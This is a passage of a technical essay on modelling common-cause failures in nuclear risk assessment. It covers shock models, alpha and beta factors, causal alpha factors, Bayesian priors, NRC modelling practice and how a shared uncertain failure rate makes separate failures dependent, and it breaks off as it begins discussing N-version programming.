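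### Shocks

The binomial failure rate model attributes common-cause failures to shocks that strike the whole group at random times. In each shock, every unit fails with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Units also fail on their own between shocks. A later version, by the statistician Corwin Atwood, adds rarer lethal shocks that disable every unit.

The model therefore has four parameters, whatever the size of the group: the rate of ordinary shocks μ, the chance ρ that a unit fails in one, the rate of lethal shocks ω, and the rate of independent failure. For a group of m units:

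rate of losing all m in one shock = μρᵐ + ω

Picoco and Rychkov (2024), in *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA*, converted published alpha factors for four diesel generators into these terms. The generators had to run for 24 hours, and each failed about once in 850 hours of running. In the converted model, an ordinary shock occurred about every 11,500 hours and gave each generator a 49 per cent chance of failing. A lethal shock occurred about every 490,000 hours.

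All four generators would fail in about 6 per cent of ordinary shocks. Ordinary shocks are so much more frequent than "lethal" ones that they would still cause about 70 per cent of the losses of all four. Over a 24-hour run, the chance that one shock disables all four is about 1.7 in 10,000. Multiplying the four generators' separate failure probabilities gives about 6 in 10 million, which is lower by a factor of more than 250.

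The shock model gives predictions for group sizes that nobody has observed, which alpha factors cannot do. With these parameters, a single shock disables the whole group 7.1 times per million hours if there are four generators, 4.6 times if there are five and 3.3 times if there are six. The rate cannot fall below 2.0 per million hours, which is the rate of lethal shocks. This seems more realistic than the beta-factor model, in which the fifth generator adds almost no protection, or the geometric mean of the Reactor Safety Study, which keeps falling toward zero as generators are added.

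However, these predictions assume that each unit has the same 51 per cent chance of surviving an ordinary shock, independently of the others, in a group of any size. The model's fit to the four generators is no evidence for this assumption, because Picoco and Rychkov solved for four parameters from four known figures, which guaranteed a fit. They list validation on groups of other sizes as future work.

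They were mainly interested in timing. Most models treat a common-cause failure as simultaneous, but a shared fault may stop one generator in the second hour and another in the twentieth. In their model, a shock gives each generator a new random failure time, and only failures within the 24 hours count. They simulated ten million runs and recovered the original parameters to within about 5 per cent. This confirms that the program works as designed, but testing whether real generators fail on this schedule would require records of when each one stopped.

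Group size also matters when several reactors share a site. Some models put the emergency diesel generators of neighboring reactors into one group. But INL collected its events one reactor at a time, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. Analysts worry that factors from those counts overstate the risk across reactors, since equipment at different reactors is probably less strongly coupled. INL plans a limited count of events by site, covering diesel generators and parts of the service water system. Until then, it is plausible that the factors overstate the risk, but unknown by how much.

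### A worked example: auxiliary feedwater

At Three Mile Island, closed valves in the auxiliary feedwater system kept water from the steam generators. Suppose a system of this kind draws water from a single storage tank and delivers it through four valves. It needs at least two working valves, so it fails if the tank fails or if three or more valves fail. The figures in this example are made up.

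Three valves can fail in several ways. With the probabilities defined above, and leaving out combinations of two or more shared events, the total is approximately:

P(three or more fail) = 4Q₁³ + 12Q₁Q₂ + 4Q₃ + Q₄

The first term covers independent failures of three valves, which can happen in four ways because four valves form four triples. The second covers a shared failure of two valves combined with an independent failure of one of the other two. The last two terms cover single events that disable three or four valves at once.

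Suppose each valve fails on its own 4 times in 1,000 demands, Q₂ is 5 in 100,000, Q₃ is 1 in 100,000 and Q₄ is 5 in 100,000. Per million demands, the independent term is then about 0.26, the mixed term is 2.4, and the term for events that disable three or four valves at once is 90. The last term is about 350 times the first, even though a given valve fails alone more than 40 times as often as a single event disables three or more valves.

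The valves therefore stop the system about 92.7 times per million demands. If the tank fails 5 times per million, the total is about 97.7. The independent terms, which are the tank and the separate valve failures, contribute about 5.26 of that. An estimate based on them alone is too low by a factor of about 19:

97.7 / 5.26 ≈ 19

For the valves alone, the same omission understates the risk by a factor of about 360. The error for the whole system is much smaller because the tank has no spare, so leaving out common causes doesn't affect its part of the calculation.

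The compressed-air tank in the first section showed the same pattern. If this plant added a second, fully separate water tank, its risk would fall by about 5 per cent. The relative error from ignoring common causes would rise from a factor of 19 to about 360, even though the valves were unchanged.

### Splitting the events by cause

So far the alpha factors have lumped all causes together. This suits a general risk model of a plant, which has to allow for every cause, but it is less suitable for judging a failure that has already happened.

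When NRC inspectors find that a plant has made a mistake, such as lubricating a pump with the wrong grease, the agency estimates how much the mistake raised the risk of an accident. *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment* (Kelly, Shen and colleagues, 2010) describes these estimates as retrospective assessments, in which analysts map an observed failure into the plant's risk model. If only one of two pumps failed, the analyst raises the probability of a joint failure, because the same grease could have disabled the other pump too. According to NRC guidance, this adjustment is often a substantial part of a mistake's estimated risk.

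For a pair of pumps that technicians test in turn, α₂ is the chance that both have failed, given that a test has found one failed. Plant operators objected that if damp caused the failure, the estimate should not include joint failures from bad design or careless maintenance, as the ordinary α₂ does. O'Connor and Mosleh developed a version that accounts for the cause in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, and INL adapted it for the NRC as the causal alpha factor model.

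The analyst sorts all failure events by cause and calculates a separate alpha factor within each group. A made-up record for pairs of pumps shows the method:

| Cause | Failure events | Events in which both pumps failed | α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | 800 | 4 | 0.005 |
| Human error | 150 | 3 | 0.02 |
| Environment | 50 | 3 | 0.06 |
| All causes | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

The overall factor is the average of the separate factors, weighted by each cause's share of the events:

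0.8 × 0.005 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.01

Two of the three factors are therefore higher than the overall factor, and Ma and colleagues say this often puzzles readers. The separate factors do not add up to the overall one because splitting the joint failures by cause also splits the total number of failures.

INL uses five groups: component (such as wear and other internal faults), design (including manufacture and installation), environment, human, and "other", which includes unknown causes. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give these figures:

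| Cause of the failure | α₂ | Chance that both pumps have failed |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 0.0107 | 1 in 93 |
| Design | 0.0152 | 1 in 66 |
| Human | 0.0194 | 1 in 52 |
| Environment | 0.0347 | 1 in 29 |

The overall factor is below the three listed, so the factors for the component and "other" groups must be lower on average. In the wrong-grease case, using the factor for the human group would make the chance of a joint failure 1.8 times what the generic factor gives. For these pumps, the cause-specific factor is higher than the generic one in three of the five groups, which weakens the operators' objection that the generic factor included causes unrelated to the failure. Results for other equipment vary widely. Across INL's categories, the design factor for two units ranges from about 90 per cent below the generic factor to 230 per cent above it.

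### Doubts about the causal model

The causal model includes the cause of a failure but not the coupling factor that exposed several units to it. O'Connor's original proposal split the alpha factors by coupling factor. Ma and colleagues explain in their 2021 report that this requires counting all the failures that could have spread through each coupling factor, including those that did not spread. Counting by cause gives the same result only if each cause spreads through a single coupling factor.

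The records do not fit that condition. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) cites an INL comparison of 16 causes and 11 coupling factors in 434 US common-cause events from 1997 to 2020. Each cause usually spread through several coupling factors, and each coupling factor carried several causes. A plant where one crew maintains both pumps would therefore get the same human-error factor as a plant where separate crews follow separate procedures. This is a serious limitation when judging a mistake at a particular plant, because the coupling there largely determines whether the second pump was in danger.

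Wishart and colleagues work for EPRI and Westinghouse, on the side of the industry that the NRC assesses. Their most damaging criticism, which others can check against the records, is that the database allows only one cause for each failure, although most failures need several. They repeat an example from the NRC's own coding guide, in which a pump fails because of high humidity. A maintenance crew had not sealed the pump's control cabinet properly, and a steam leak then filled the room with damp air. An analyst could reasonably code the cause as environment or as human error. With the motor-driven pump figures, the chance of a joint failure is either 1 in 29 or 1 in 52, depending on the choice.

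Coders have made such choices inconsistently. For one event, they listed the cause as an installation error, which belongs to the design group, in the common-cause record, but as an inadequate procedure, which belongs to the human group, in the records of the two individual failures. Wishart and colleagues also doubt that "wear" is often the underlying cause, because plants inspect and replace parts before they are due to wear out. Many failures coded as wear may be maintenance failures, and moving them to the correct group would change the factors for both groups.

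For failures with unknown causes, the database lists two common-cause events and about 438 independent failures, which gives an extremely low alpha factor. Wishart and colleagues think this probably reflects the coding rather than the equipment, since investigators may look harder for a cause when several units fail at once. If so, the alpha factors for the known causes are too high, because many of the 438 independent failures belong in those groups and would raise the total number of events there without adding common-cause events.

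Wishart and colleagues would also remove failures caused by extreme environmental stress, such as debris clogging a plant's cooling water intake. The two-unit alpha factor for this cause is 0.219, about ten times the average for all causes. These failures are not random, because the same debris can force the reactor to shut down and disable the pumps it then needs. An average joint-failure probability applied after every kind of mishap therefore attributes the risk to the wrong mishaps. They recommend modelling the pump failures as a consequence of the debris. This approach is better in principle and matches how PRA treats fires and floods. It would make estimates safer only if analysts built those models before deleting the events from the common-cause data, since otherwise the calculation would omit the risk.

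Dividing a small set of joint failures by cause also leaves very few in each group. Analysts measure the resulting uncertainty with an error factor, usually the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, and about 5 per cent have one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues regard any estimate with an error factor above 20 as undetermined and would remove it from the published tables.

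In their 2026 paper, Ma and colleagues from INL and the NRC, with Mosleh as a co-author, share some of these doubts. They acknowledge that the cause groups often do not match the mistakes that the NRC has to judge, and that the causal factors combine dissimilar components and kinds of failure. They now prefer factors based on component type, such as pumps or valves, both for general risk models and for judging events. The NRC is still evaluating whether to use the causal factors but plans no more research on them.

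A general plant model would gain little from the causal factors in any case, because it doesn't normally divide component failures by cause, and the weighted average of the causal factors equals the ordinary alpha factor by construction.

Wishart and colleagues suggest repairing the database instead. They would let coders divide a failure between causes, for example half to wear and half to the maintenance program that should have caught it, and would require the same coding in both sets of records. They accept that this would mean reassessing every failure in the database, including the independent ones. These changes would reduce arbitrary choices between causes, but an analyst judging the wrong-grease case would still have to find out whether the same crew had greased the second pump.

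## Estimating the parameters from few events and from judgement

The worked examples so far began with clear counts of events in which one, two or more pumps failed, but real records are less clear. A report may describe one pump that would not start and another that was running hot, without stating whether the two problems had the same cause. An analyst has to decide how far to count this as a double failure before calculating a β or an alpha factor.

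### From an event report to a count

For US nuclear plants, staff at INL make these decisions and enter them in a database they maintain for the NRC. Under the NRC's guidance, they search the event reports that plants file with the agency and the industry's records of component failures. An event qualifies if two or more similar components failed or deteriorated from one shared cause, close enough in time that the system might not have done its job. Staff leave out failures that began in other equipment, such as a power supply serving two pumps, if the plant's risk model should already include that equipment.

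They then describe each event with an impact vector, a list of weights for the possible numbers of failed components. For a pair of pumps the list has three entries, for no failures, one failure and two failures. If both pumps clearly failed for the same reason on the same day, the entries are 0, 0 and 1. In doubtful cases the analyst spreads the event over several entries, using three judgments. Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014), in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, reproduce the NRC's scales, which are roughly as follows for standby equipment:

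| Weight | State of the component | Successful tests or uses between the two faults | Evidence of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Failed completely | None | The analyst believes the cause was the same |
| 0.5 | Partly working, such as a pump with hot bearings | One | Not stated in the report, but the evidence points to it |
| 0.1 | Slightly degraded | Two | The report gives different causes, but some evidence links them |

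Suppose technicians find that pump A will not start and that pump B's bearings are running hot. Nobody had used pump B successfully in between. The report names no common cause, but both pumps had recently received the same grease. The weights are 1.0 for pump A, 0.5 for pump B, 1.0 for timing and 0.5 for the shared cause:

double failures = 1.0 × 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.25

The event adds a quarter of a double failure and one single failure to the record. Together these still amount to one and a half failed pumps, one for A and half for B.

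An analyst who was certain the grease was to blame would have entered 0.5 double failures, while one who thought the link was weak would have entered 0.05. This judgment changes the event's contribution tenfold, and the record for a type of pump may contain only a few such events.

The rules also differ between databases. Suppose two pumps that run continuously fail three weeks apart from the same cause, and the risk model assumes they must run for 24 hours. The NRC's timing scale gives the event no weight, because its lowest category ends at three times that period, or 72 hours. The International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange, which pools records from several countries, would give it 0.5. Rowlands and El-Shanawany's proposed rule for British reactors would give it 1.0.

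INL has two data analysts review the coding of each event, a risk analyst compare the results with experience, and outside experts, usually from industry, carry out a final review. In *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) accept that analysts can still interpret the same event differently.

### Adapting events from other plants

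No single plant has enough joint failures for a useful estimate, so analysts borrow events from other plants and give less relevant events less weight. Suppose clam shells clogged both cooling pumps at a plant on a lake. An analyst studying a plant that draws its water from deep wells might multiply that event's impact vector by an applicability factor of 0.1, because shells are unlikely to reach its pumps.

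Discounting a single event from another plant is reasonable, but the practice can bias the total. Analysts can easily explain why another plant's mishap could not happen at theirs, but find it much harder to think of mishaps that could happen only at theirs. If they discount other plants' events without adding any that are peculiar to their own, the estimate will be too low.

Analysts must also adjust event data for group size. Suppose an event disabled two pumps in a group of four, and the plant under study has only two pumps. Of the six possible pairs among the four pumps, one contains both failed pumps, four contain one, and one contains none. The event therefore counts as one-sixth of a double failure and two-thirds of a single failure.

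Applying failure data from a small group of pumps to a larger one requires a guess, because nobody observed the extra pumps. Analysts use a factor ρ, the chance that each additional pump would also have failed. If both pumps of a pair failed, the chance that two more would have failed is ρ². INL once recommended values of ρ up to 0.85, but lowered the maximum to 0.5 in its 2003 update because it judged the earlier values very conservative. The same double failure counts as 0.72 of a quadruple failure when ρ is 0.85, and as 0.25 when ρ is 0.5.

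INL treats complete failures, in which every component in the group clearly failed at once, separately from partial ones. It fits a curve to the proportion of events that were complete in groups of each size. From 1995 to 2005, groups of four had two complete failures, but the fitted value is 5.8. Partial failures, adjusted from groups of all sizes, add another 10.4, so INL estimated α₄ from the equivalent of 16.2 quadruple failures. Pooling makes an estimate possible where the direct count is close to zero, but the result depends heavily on the rules for adjusting the other events.

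### Combining the count with a prior

Even with borrowed events, many component types have no recorded joint failures. A simple count would then put α₂ at zero, which few engineers would believe. INL therefore uses Bayesian updating, which combines the count for a component type with a prior, an estimate based on broader experience.

For a pair, the prior works like a small number of imaginary events added to the real ones. Ma and colleagues reproduce one from 2010 that is equivalent to 0.473 double failures among about 27.1 failure events. If the record for a component has n events, of which n₂ were double failures, the updated estimate is:

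α₂ = (0.473 + n₂) / (27.1 + n)

The table shows how the prior loses influence as the record grows.

| Failure events on record | Double failures among them | α₂ from the count alone | α₂ with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No estimate | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The 2010 prior came from the equivalent of about 2,170 failure events, but INL deliberately made it broad, so it carries only as much weight as 27 events. A component's own record can therefore outweigh the average for all components fairly soon. When that record is short, however, the choice of prior can matter more than the data.

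The choice of prior can change the estimate substantially. EDF Energy's Advanced Gas-cooled Reactors in Britain contain many components that no other reactor has, and early analysis of their own records gave zero for α₃ and above. To test a method, Rowlands and El-Shanawany made up a record of 14 events in a group of four components. A single component failed in 11 events, two failed together in two events, three in one, and all four in none. With a flat prior, which treats every possible mix of the four alpha factors as equally likely, they estimated α₄ at about 1 in 18. With the 2010 US prior for groups of four, the same record gives about 1 in 300.

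A flat prior assumes, before any data, that a quarter of all failures disable all four components. Almost no reliability engineer would expect this, so the prior is less neutral than it sounds. The US prior has a better basis because it uses recorded failures, though from different equipment.

Rowlands and El-Shanawany also tried updating each alpha factor separately, which is simpler. The resulting averages added up to 1.12, but fractions of the same events must add up to 1. They considered the error larger than expected and recommended further study.

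US priors have changed considerably between versions. For a group of two components, the mean of α₂ fell from 0.047 in the 1998 version to 0.0175 in the 2010 version. For the loss of all components in a group of eight, the mean of α₈ fell from 0.0091 to 0.00019, a factor of almost fifty. The versions used data from different periods, and the lower limit on ρ probably also had a large effect on big groups.

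Ma and colleagues also found that the published priors were not always the ones in use. The parameter reports from 2007 to 2015 printed the 2007 priors, but the software still contained the 2005 set, in which α₂ for a pair was 58 per cent higher. The error would have raised the estimates for components with very short records, but would have had little effect on those with long ones.

### Fewer events each year

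US plants report far fewer common-cause failures than they used to. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, give these counts:

| Period | Common-cause events | Events per year | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
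| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The last period covers only four years, but the annual rate still fell by a factor of ten. This is probably good for safety, but it does not show that the alpha factors fell. An alpha factor is a proportion of all failure events, so if separate failures became rarer by the same factor, α₂ would be unchanged.

The decline is a problem for the estimates. Analysts have to divide the events among many component types, kinds of failure and group sizes, so 13 events leave most categories empty. In an empty category, the updated estimate is the prior, reduced a little by any separate failures on record.

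The prior also draws on older events than the data it supplements. INL built the priors for its latest estimates from events between 1997 and 2015, about two-fifths of which happened in the first five years, and then updated the priors with data from 2006 to 2020. If joint failures have become a smaller share of all failures since the 1990s, estimates that depend on the prior will be too high. Some events in the ten-year overlap are also counted twice, which makes the results look slightly more certain than they are, but this effect should be small because the prior has so little weight.

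INL could keep more events by using a longer period, but it has twice moved the start of its data later, from 1985 to 1991 and then to 1997, because earlier years had many more events and no longer seemed representative. It now uses the most recent 15 years and updates the estimates every five years. The next update, which Ma and colleagues planned for 2026, will cover 2011 to 2025. If events continued at 3.3 a year after 2020, that period contains about 90, compared with about 155 in the previous one. Ma and colleagues think INL may need a new method to get meaningful estimates from so few events.

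The count may shrink further. Wishart and colleagues found that in 53 of the events from 2006 to 2020, about a third, settings such as the pressure at which a valve should open had drifted out of tolerance. They think these settings were outside the plants' technical limits but that the equipment could still have done its job. Removing these events would hardly change the alpha factors, because INL already excludes them when it calculates priors. It would mainly show that there were even fewer actual failures than the totals suggest.

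### Different priors for pumps, valves and strainers

Newer data indicate that joint failures make up a larger share of failures in some types of component than in others. Until recently, INL used one generic prior for every type, which was consistent with the NRC's 1989 guide, where the share appeared similar across all equipment. When INL calculated separate priors, the average values for pumps and generators were 40 to 70 per cent below the generic ones. Those for valves were 20 to 100 per cent above, and those for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, were two to three times higher. Before considering a component's own record, an analyst would therefore judge a failed strainer more than three times as likely as a failed pump to be part of a joint failure.

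A mass of weed or ice reaches every intake at the same time, which plausibly explains the strainer figure. A pump and a strainer in the same cooling system can share maintenance staff and still have very different exposure to the environment.

Updating with the actual records reduced the differences between the old and new estimates, as expected. For pumps and generators, the final values were 10 to 70 per cent below those from the generic prior. For valves, they ranged from 20 per cent below to 100 per cent above. INL plans to use the separate priors in the 2026 update and put the results into the NRC's standard plant models. Separate priors remove one source of error, but each is based on fewer joint failures than the generic prior, so they may be less stable from one update to the next.

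### Setting β with a checklist

Engineers who design a new system, or work in an industry without a failure database, have no failure counts to start from. They often estimate β by scoring the system's defenses against shared causes.

British nuclear analysts use the Unified Partial Method, which has eight categories:

- redundancy and diversity
- physical separation
- environmental testing
- analysis of the design
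- understanding of the equipment
- safety culture
- how operators interact with the system
- control of the environment

The analyst grades the system in each category, looks up a score for each grade, adds the scores and divides by a constant to get β. The result ranges from about 0.001 for the best possible grades to about 0.3 for the worst. Because the scores add, one bad category keeps β high however good the others are. Two pumps in separate buildings still have a substantial β if one poorly trained crew maintains both. Adding the scores fits the history of nuclear and aircraft failures better than a method that lets good separation cancel out bad maintenance.

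Rowlands and El-Shanawany list several weaknesses. The weights originally came from an analysis of electrical systems and discussions with engineers, so they have little connection with operating experience. The method does not distinguish between equipment that runs continuously and equipment on standby, or account for changes over time. However, it requires the analyst to examine the actual system, whereas a database average does not reflect whether two particular pumps share a room.

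The checklist in IEC 61508 works in a similar way. Engineers answer questions about separation, diversity, complexity, procedures, training and environment, and collect points for each defense. The total determines β, with a different scale for logic units, such as a safety computer, than for sensors and the valves or switches they control:

| Total points | β for logic units | β for sensors and final devices |
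|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 70 to under 120 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 45 to under 70 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Under 45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A sensor system with 69 points has a β of 0.05, and one more point cuts it to 0.02. For a redundant pair, that extra point reduces the calculated risk by more than half, yet it could come from a slightly generous answer about training. A designer who needs to meet a target therefore has a strong incentive to find it. An engineer whose score is close to a boundary should calculate the risk with both values of β.

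### How the checklists compare with experience

Field data differ from the checklists' estimates in both directions. Rowlands and El-Shanawany cite a 2010 comparison for the French utility EDF, in which the Unified Partial Method gave significantly higher joint-failure probabilities than a model based on plant data. Another study, which used records of diesel generators and similar systems, suggested that three of the method's weights might need adjustment. The US figures are also fairly low. For example, the previous section's α₂ for motor-driven pumps implies a β of about 0.01.

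Offshore oil and gas data, by contrast, gave β values generally higher than those engineers had been using. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, published the values in 2015 after reviewing about 12,000 maintenance notifications for safety equipment such as shutdown valves, gas detectors and pressure sensors. For several kinds of equipment, β was a tenth or more. The highest value in the IEC table is a tenth, and the standard reserves it for sensors and valves with poor defenses.

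Equipment in salt air may well have more shared failures than pumps in a nuclear plant. Different counting rules could also explain part of the gap. An investigator who counts every fault that recurs across many similar detectors will get a higher β than one who counts only faults that disabled a redundant pair within a day. An engineer who borrows a field value therefore needs to know both what kind of equipment the investigators studied and what they counted as a joint failure.

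In the mid-1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, tested how much estimates of common-cause failure depend on the analyst. About ten teams estimated the effect of shared causes on the same feedwater systems at the Grohnde nuclear plant in West Germany. They first worked separately, then compared their assumptions and repeated the analysis. Their first estimates differed widely, partly because the teams had included different dependencies and interpreted the same failure data differently. The estimates were closer once the teams had agreed on these points.

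This suggests that clear rules for interpreting events are at least as valuable as a better formula. But although the estimates agreed more closely, nobody could check them against the true failure probability. If ten teams adopt the same mistaken rule for reading event reports, their estimates will also converge.

Judgement is hard to avoid even with a large database. Wishart and colleagues consider some causal alpha factors too uncertain to publish, and suggest asking a panel of experts for those. Rowlands and El-Shanawany prefer alpha factors to the checklist, in which the analyst judges how well a system resists shared causes, because alpha factors rest on observed failures. But they note that the impact vector is partly subjective too, since the analyst has to judge what past events mean. They propose combining the two methods by using the checklist's categories to adjust alpha factors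 for a particular plant. The estimate would then reflect local facts again, though someone would still have to decide how large each adjustment should be.

### Where standard practice overstates the risk

Much of this history is about engineers who underestimated shared causes, but analysts who try hard to avoid that mistake can overestimate them. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* (2025) describes two ways in which the agency's own plant models had done this.

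One was to put the same component in several overlapping groups. At one site with five diesel generators, the model for each reactor contained seven groups, such as all five generators, those from one manufacturer, and the two that belonged to one reactor. Each group adds its own probability of joint failure, so if two groups include the same pair, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of that pair failing together, the model counts 2 in 10,000. For this site, staff recommended a single group for each reactor, made up of its own two generators and an extra one for use in a total power loss.

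Their new rule puts redundant components in the same group if analysts use the same reliability data for them. The rule is simple and consistent, but it can overstate the risk by grouping generators from two manufacturers, even though a design fault would affect only one make. Staff acknowledge that it also understates the risk by leaving out an emergency generator that has its own reliability data, even though the same crew maintains it.

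The other was the use of ordinary alpha factors across neighboring reactors. To check whether this overstated the risk, staff searched 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 for similar failures at two reactors on one site at about the same time. They found ten, three of them complete. Six involved strainers, where debris or ice can easily affect both reactors.

Until INL completes a fuller study, staff recommend multiplying the alpha factors for joint failures across reactors by 0.1. For a group of four generators that must keep running, this lowers the probability of losing all four from 4.6 in 100,000 to 4.6 in a million. If one generator has already failed, the chance that a shared cause has disabled all four falls from 1.7 in 1,000 to 1.7 in 10,000.

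The old values were probably too high, but the factor of 0.1 is itself a rough judgment. For most kinds of failure in the comparison, only one event involved more than one reactor, such as 1 of 10 joint failures of running generators, 1 of 24 failures of relief valves to open and 1 of 9 failures of battery chargers. The search could also miss cases in which one component failed at each reactor, since neither reactor would have recorded a joint failure. Staff therefore advise analysts to test other values, and to use 0.2 or more for battery chargers and for strainers that let debris through.

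Software can contain the testing-schedule mismatch described in the previous section. Rowlands and El-Shanawany found that the program used for British plant models applied the joint-testing formula, whereas the published US alpha factors assume staggered tests. Dividing each alpha factor by its subscript (α₄ becomes α₄/4) corrected almost all of the error.

The risk can also look too high after a single component has failed. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to update a plant model after such a failure. For example, two pumps might each fail once in 1,000 demands, with a β of 0.1. If pump A fails, the analyst can assume that pump B is unaffected, which leaves its failure probability at about 1 in 1,000, assume that B has certainly failed too, or use the conditional probability that B fails given that A has, which is about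 1 in 10.

Assuming that failure is certain keeps the analyst from underestimating the risk. But Bäckström and colleagues, who work for a company that makes risk-modeling software, point out that a model that gives redundancy no credit cannot help a plant decide which improvements are worth paying for. Testing pump B can take less work than refining the estimate. If B starts and runs normally, the analyst can usually rule out a shared fault and return to the lower probability.

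Not all of the NRC's corrections lower the calculated risk, and its models still omit some shared causes. The models generally treat similar valves or circuit breakers in different safety systems as independent, because grouping them would make the groups too large for the available data. Staff also advise against modeling parts common to pumps of different types. Yet in 1998, the packing that seals the pump shaft failed in both an electric and a steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pump at one plant.

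## How a shared unknown makes separate failures dependent

The NRC's plant models usually treat similar valves in different safety systems as independent, but analysts estimate the failure probability of all those valves from the same data. If the estimate is too low for one valve, it is probably too low for the others. Analysts should therefore treat the failures as dependent, even if nothing in the plant connects the valves. The same mathematics explains why programs written by separate teams often fail on the same inputs.

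### The average of a square

Suppose two components fail independently of each other, each with probability θ. The chance that both fail is then θ². Now suppose that θ is uncertain, or that it varies from one day to the next. The chance that both fail becomes the average of θ² over its possible values:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is the average squared distance of θ from its average. The formula comes from writing θ as m + d, where m is the average and d is the deviation from it. Squaring gives m² + 2md + d². The deviations average to zero, so the middle term disappears, and the average of d² is the variance. The average of θ² is therefore m² plus the variance.

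The product rule keeps m² and drops the variance of θ. A variance is never negative, so the rule never overstates the chance that two such components fail together, and it is exact only if θ is constant. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) illustrates this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time, and the product rule gives 0.25 as the probability that both do. The actual probability is 0.26, which exceeds the product rule's answer by the variance, 0.01.

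The difference matters much more when failures are rare. Suppose two pumps fail independently of each other on any given day. Each fails in 1 of 20 starts on freezing days, which make up one day in 100, and in 1 of 2,000 starts on other days. Each pump fails about once in 1,000 starts overall, so the product rule gives about one joint failure per million. The actual joint failure rate is the average of θ², which is about 25 per million, almost all of it from the freezing days. The dependence over the year comes entirely from the weather the pumps share.

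Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, rearranges the formula to give the conditional probability:

P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = m + variance / m

For the two pumps this is about 1 in 40. The first failure is evidence that the day is freezing, so it raises the probability that the second pump will fail.

Littlewood credits Hughes with applying this idea to hardware in 1987. He compares two extreme cases in which pumps have the same average probability of failure. If pumps fail with probability 0.1 in every environment, two of them fail together once in 100 demands. If every pump fails in a tenth of environments and none fails in the rest, two pumps fail together once in 10 demands, so the second pump adds no protection.

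### Two components with one uncertain failure rate

In PRA, θ can be a failure rate that the analyst does not know exactly. Apostolakis and Kaplan described the consequences in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). An analyst usually uses one estimate for every valve of a given type. The true rate may be higher or lower than the estimate, but it is the same for all of them. An analyst who squares the mean implicitly assumes that the errors about two identical valves are unrelated. Reliability engineers call this neglected dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation.

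Suppose the uncertain rate has a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times its median. In a bell curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation σ of the rate's natural logarithm is:

σ = ln 10 / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

For a lognormal distribution, the average of θⁿ is the median to the power n, multiplied by exp(n²σ²/2). Dividing this by the mean to the power n shows how far the naive product falls short:

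two components: exp(σ²) ≈ 7.1

three components: exp(3σ²) ≈ 357

If the median is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the mean is about 2.7 in 10,000, and the results per billion demands are:

| Components that fail together | Product of the means | Average over the uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 71 | 504 |
| Three | 0.019 | 6.8 |

Much of the correction comes from a small chance that the rate is far higher than the analyst expects. For three components, half of the average comes from rates more than 357 times the median, which have a probability of about 1 in 75,000 under the distribution. Nobody has data on rates that extreme. If the analyst rules out rates above 100 times the median, which have a probability of only 1 in 2,000, the factor drops from 7.1 to 5.2 for two components and from 357 to about 70 for three. The result for two is therefore fairly robust, while the result for three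 depends heavily on the shape of the tail.

Troffaes and colleagues instead describe the uncertain rate with a gamma distribution and update it as failures occur. With a weak prior and k recorded failures, the formula gives a factor of about 1 + 1/k for two components and (1 + 1/k)(1 + 2/k) for three. One failure gives factors of 2 and 6, while ten give 1.1 and 1.3, so the correction is largest for equipment that has rarely failed.

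The correction also matters less if the model already has a common-cause term. With the mean above and a β of 0.05, shared causes disable both components about 13 times per million demands, 26 times the corrected rate for separate failures. The shared term βQ doesn't square the failure probability, so it needs no correction. The correction matters more where the model has no such term, as with similar valves in different safety systems.

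Nuclear analysts now usually handle the correlation by simulation. In each trial, the program draws one failure rate for a type of valve, uses it for every valve that relies on the same data, and calculates the risk. The analyst then averages the risk over many trials. Drawing a separate rate for each valve would reproduce the product of the means. The US standard for nuclear PRA, from the engineering societies ASME and ANS, requires analysts to account for the correlation where it is significant.

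Better data would reduce this dependence, because the valves have one true rate that the analyst could eventually learn. But the pumps' θ changes from day to day with the weather, so joint failures will keep occurring even if the analyst knows every probability exactly. Software has the same problem because its θ changes from input to input.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Ariane 501 carried two copies of one program, and both failed on the same data. N-version programming is meant to prevent this. Several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system compares the outputs and usually uses the majority result. The method relies on what Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate, called its "fundamental conjecture", that teams working separately are unlikely to make similar errors at the same point. Some engineers went further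 and calculated reliability as if the versions failed independently.

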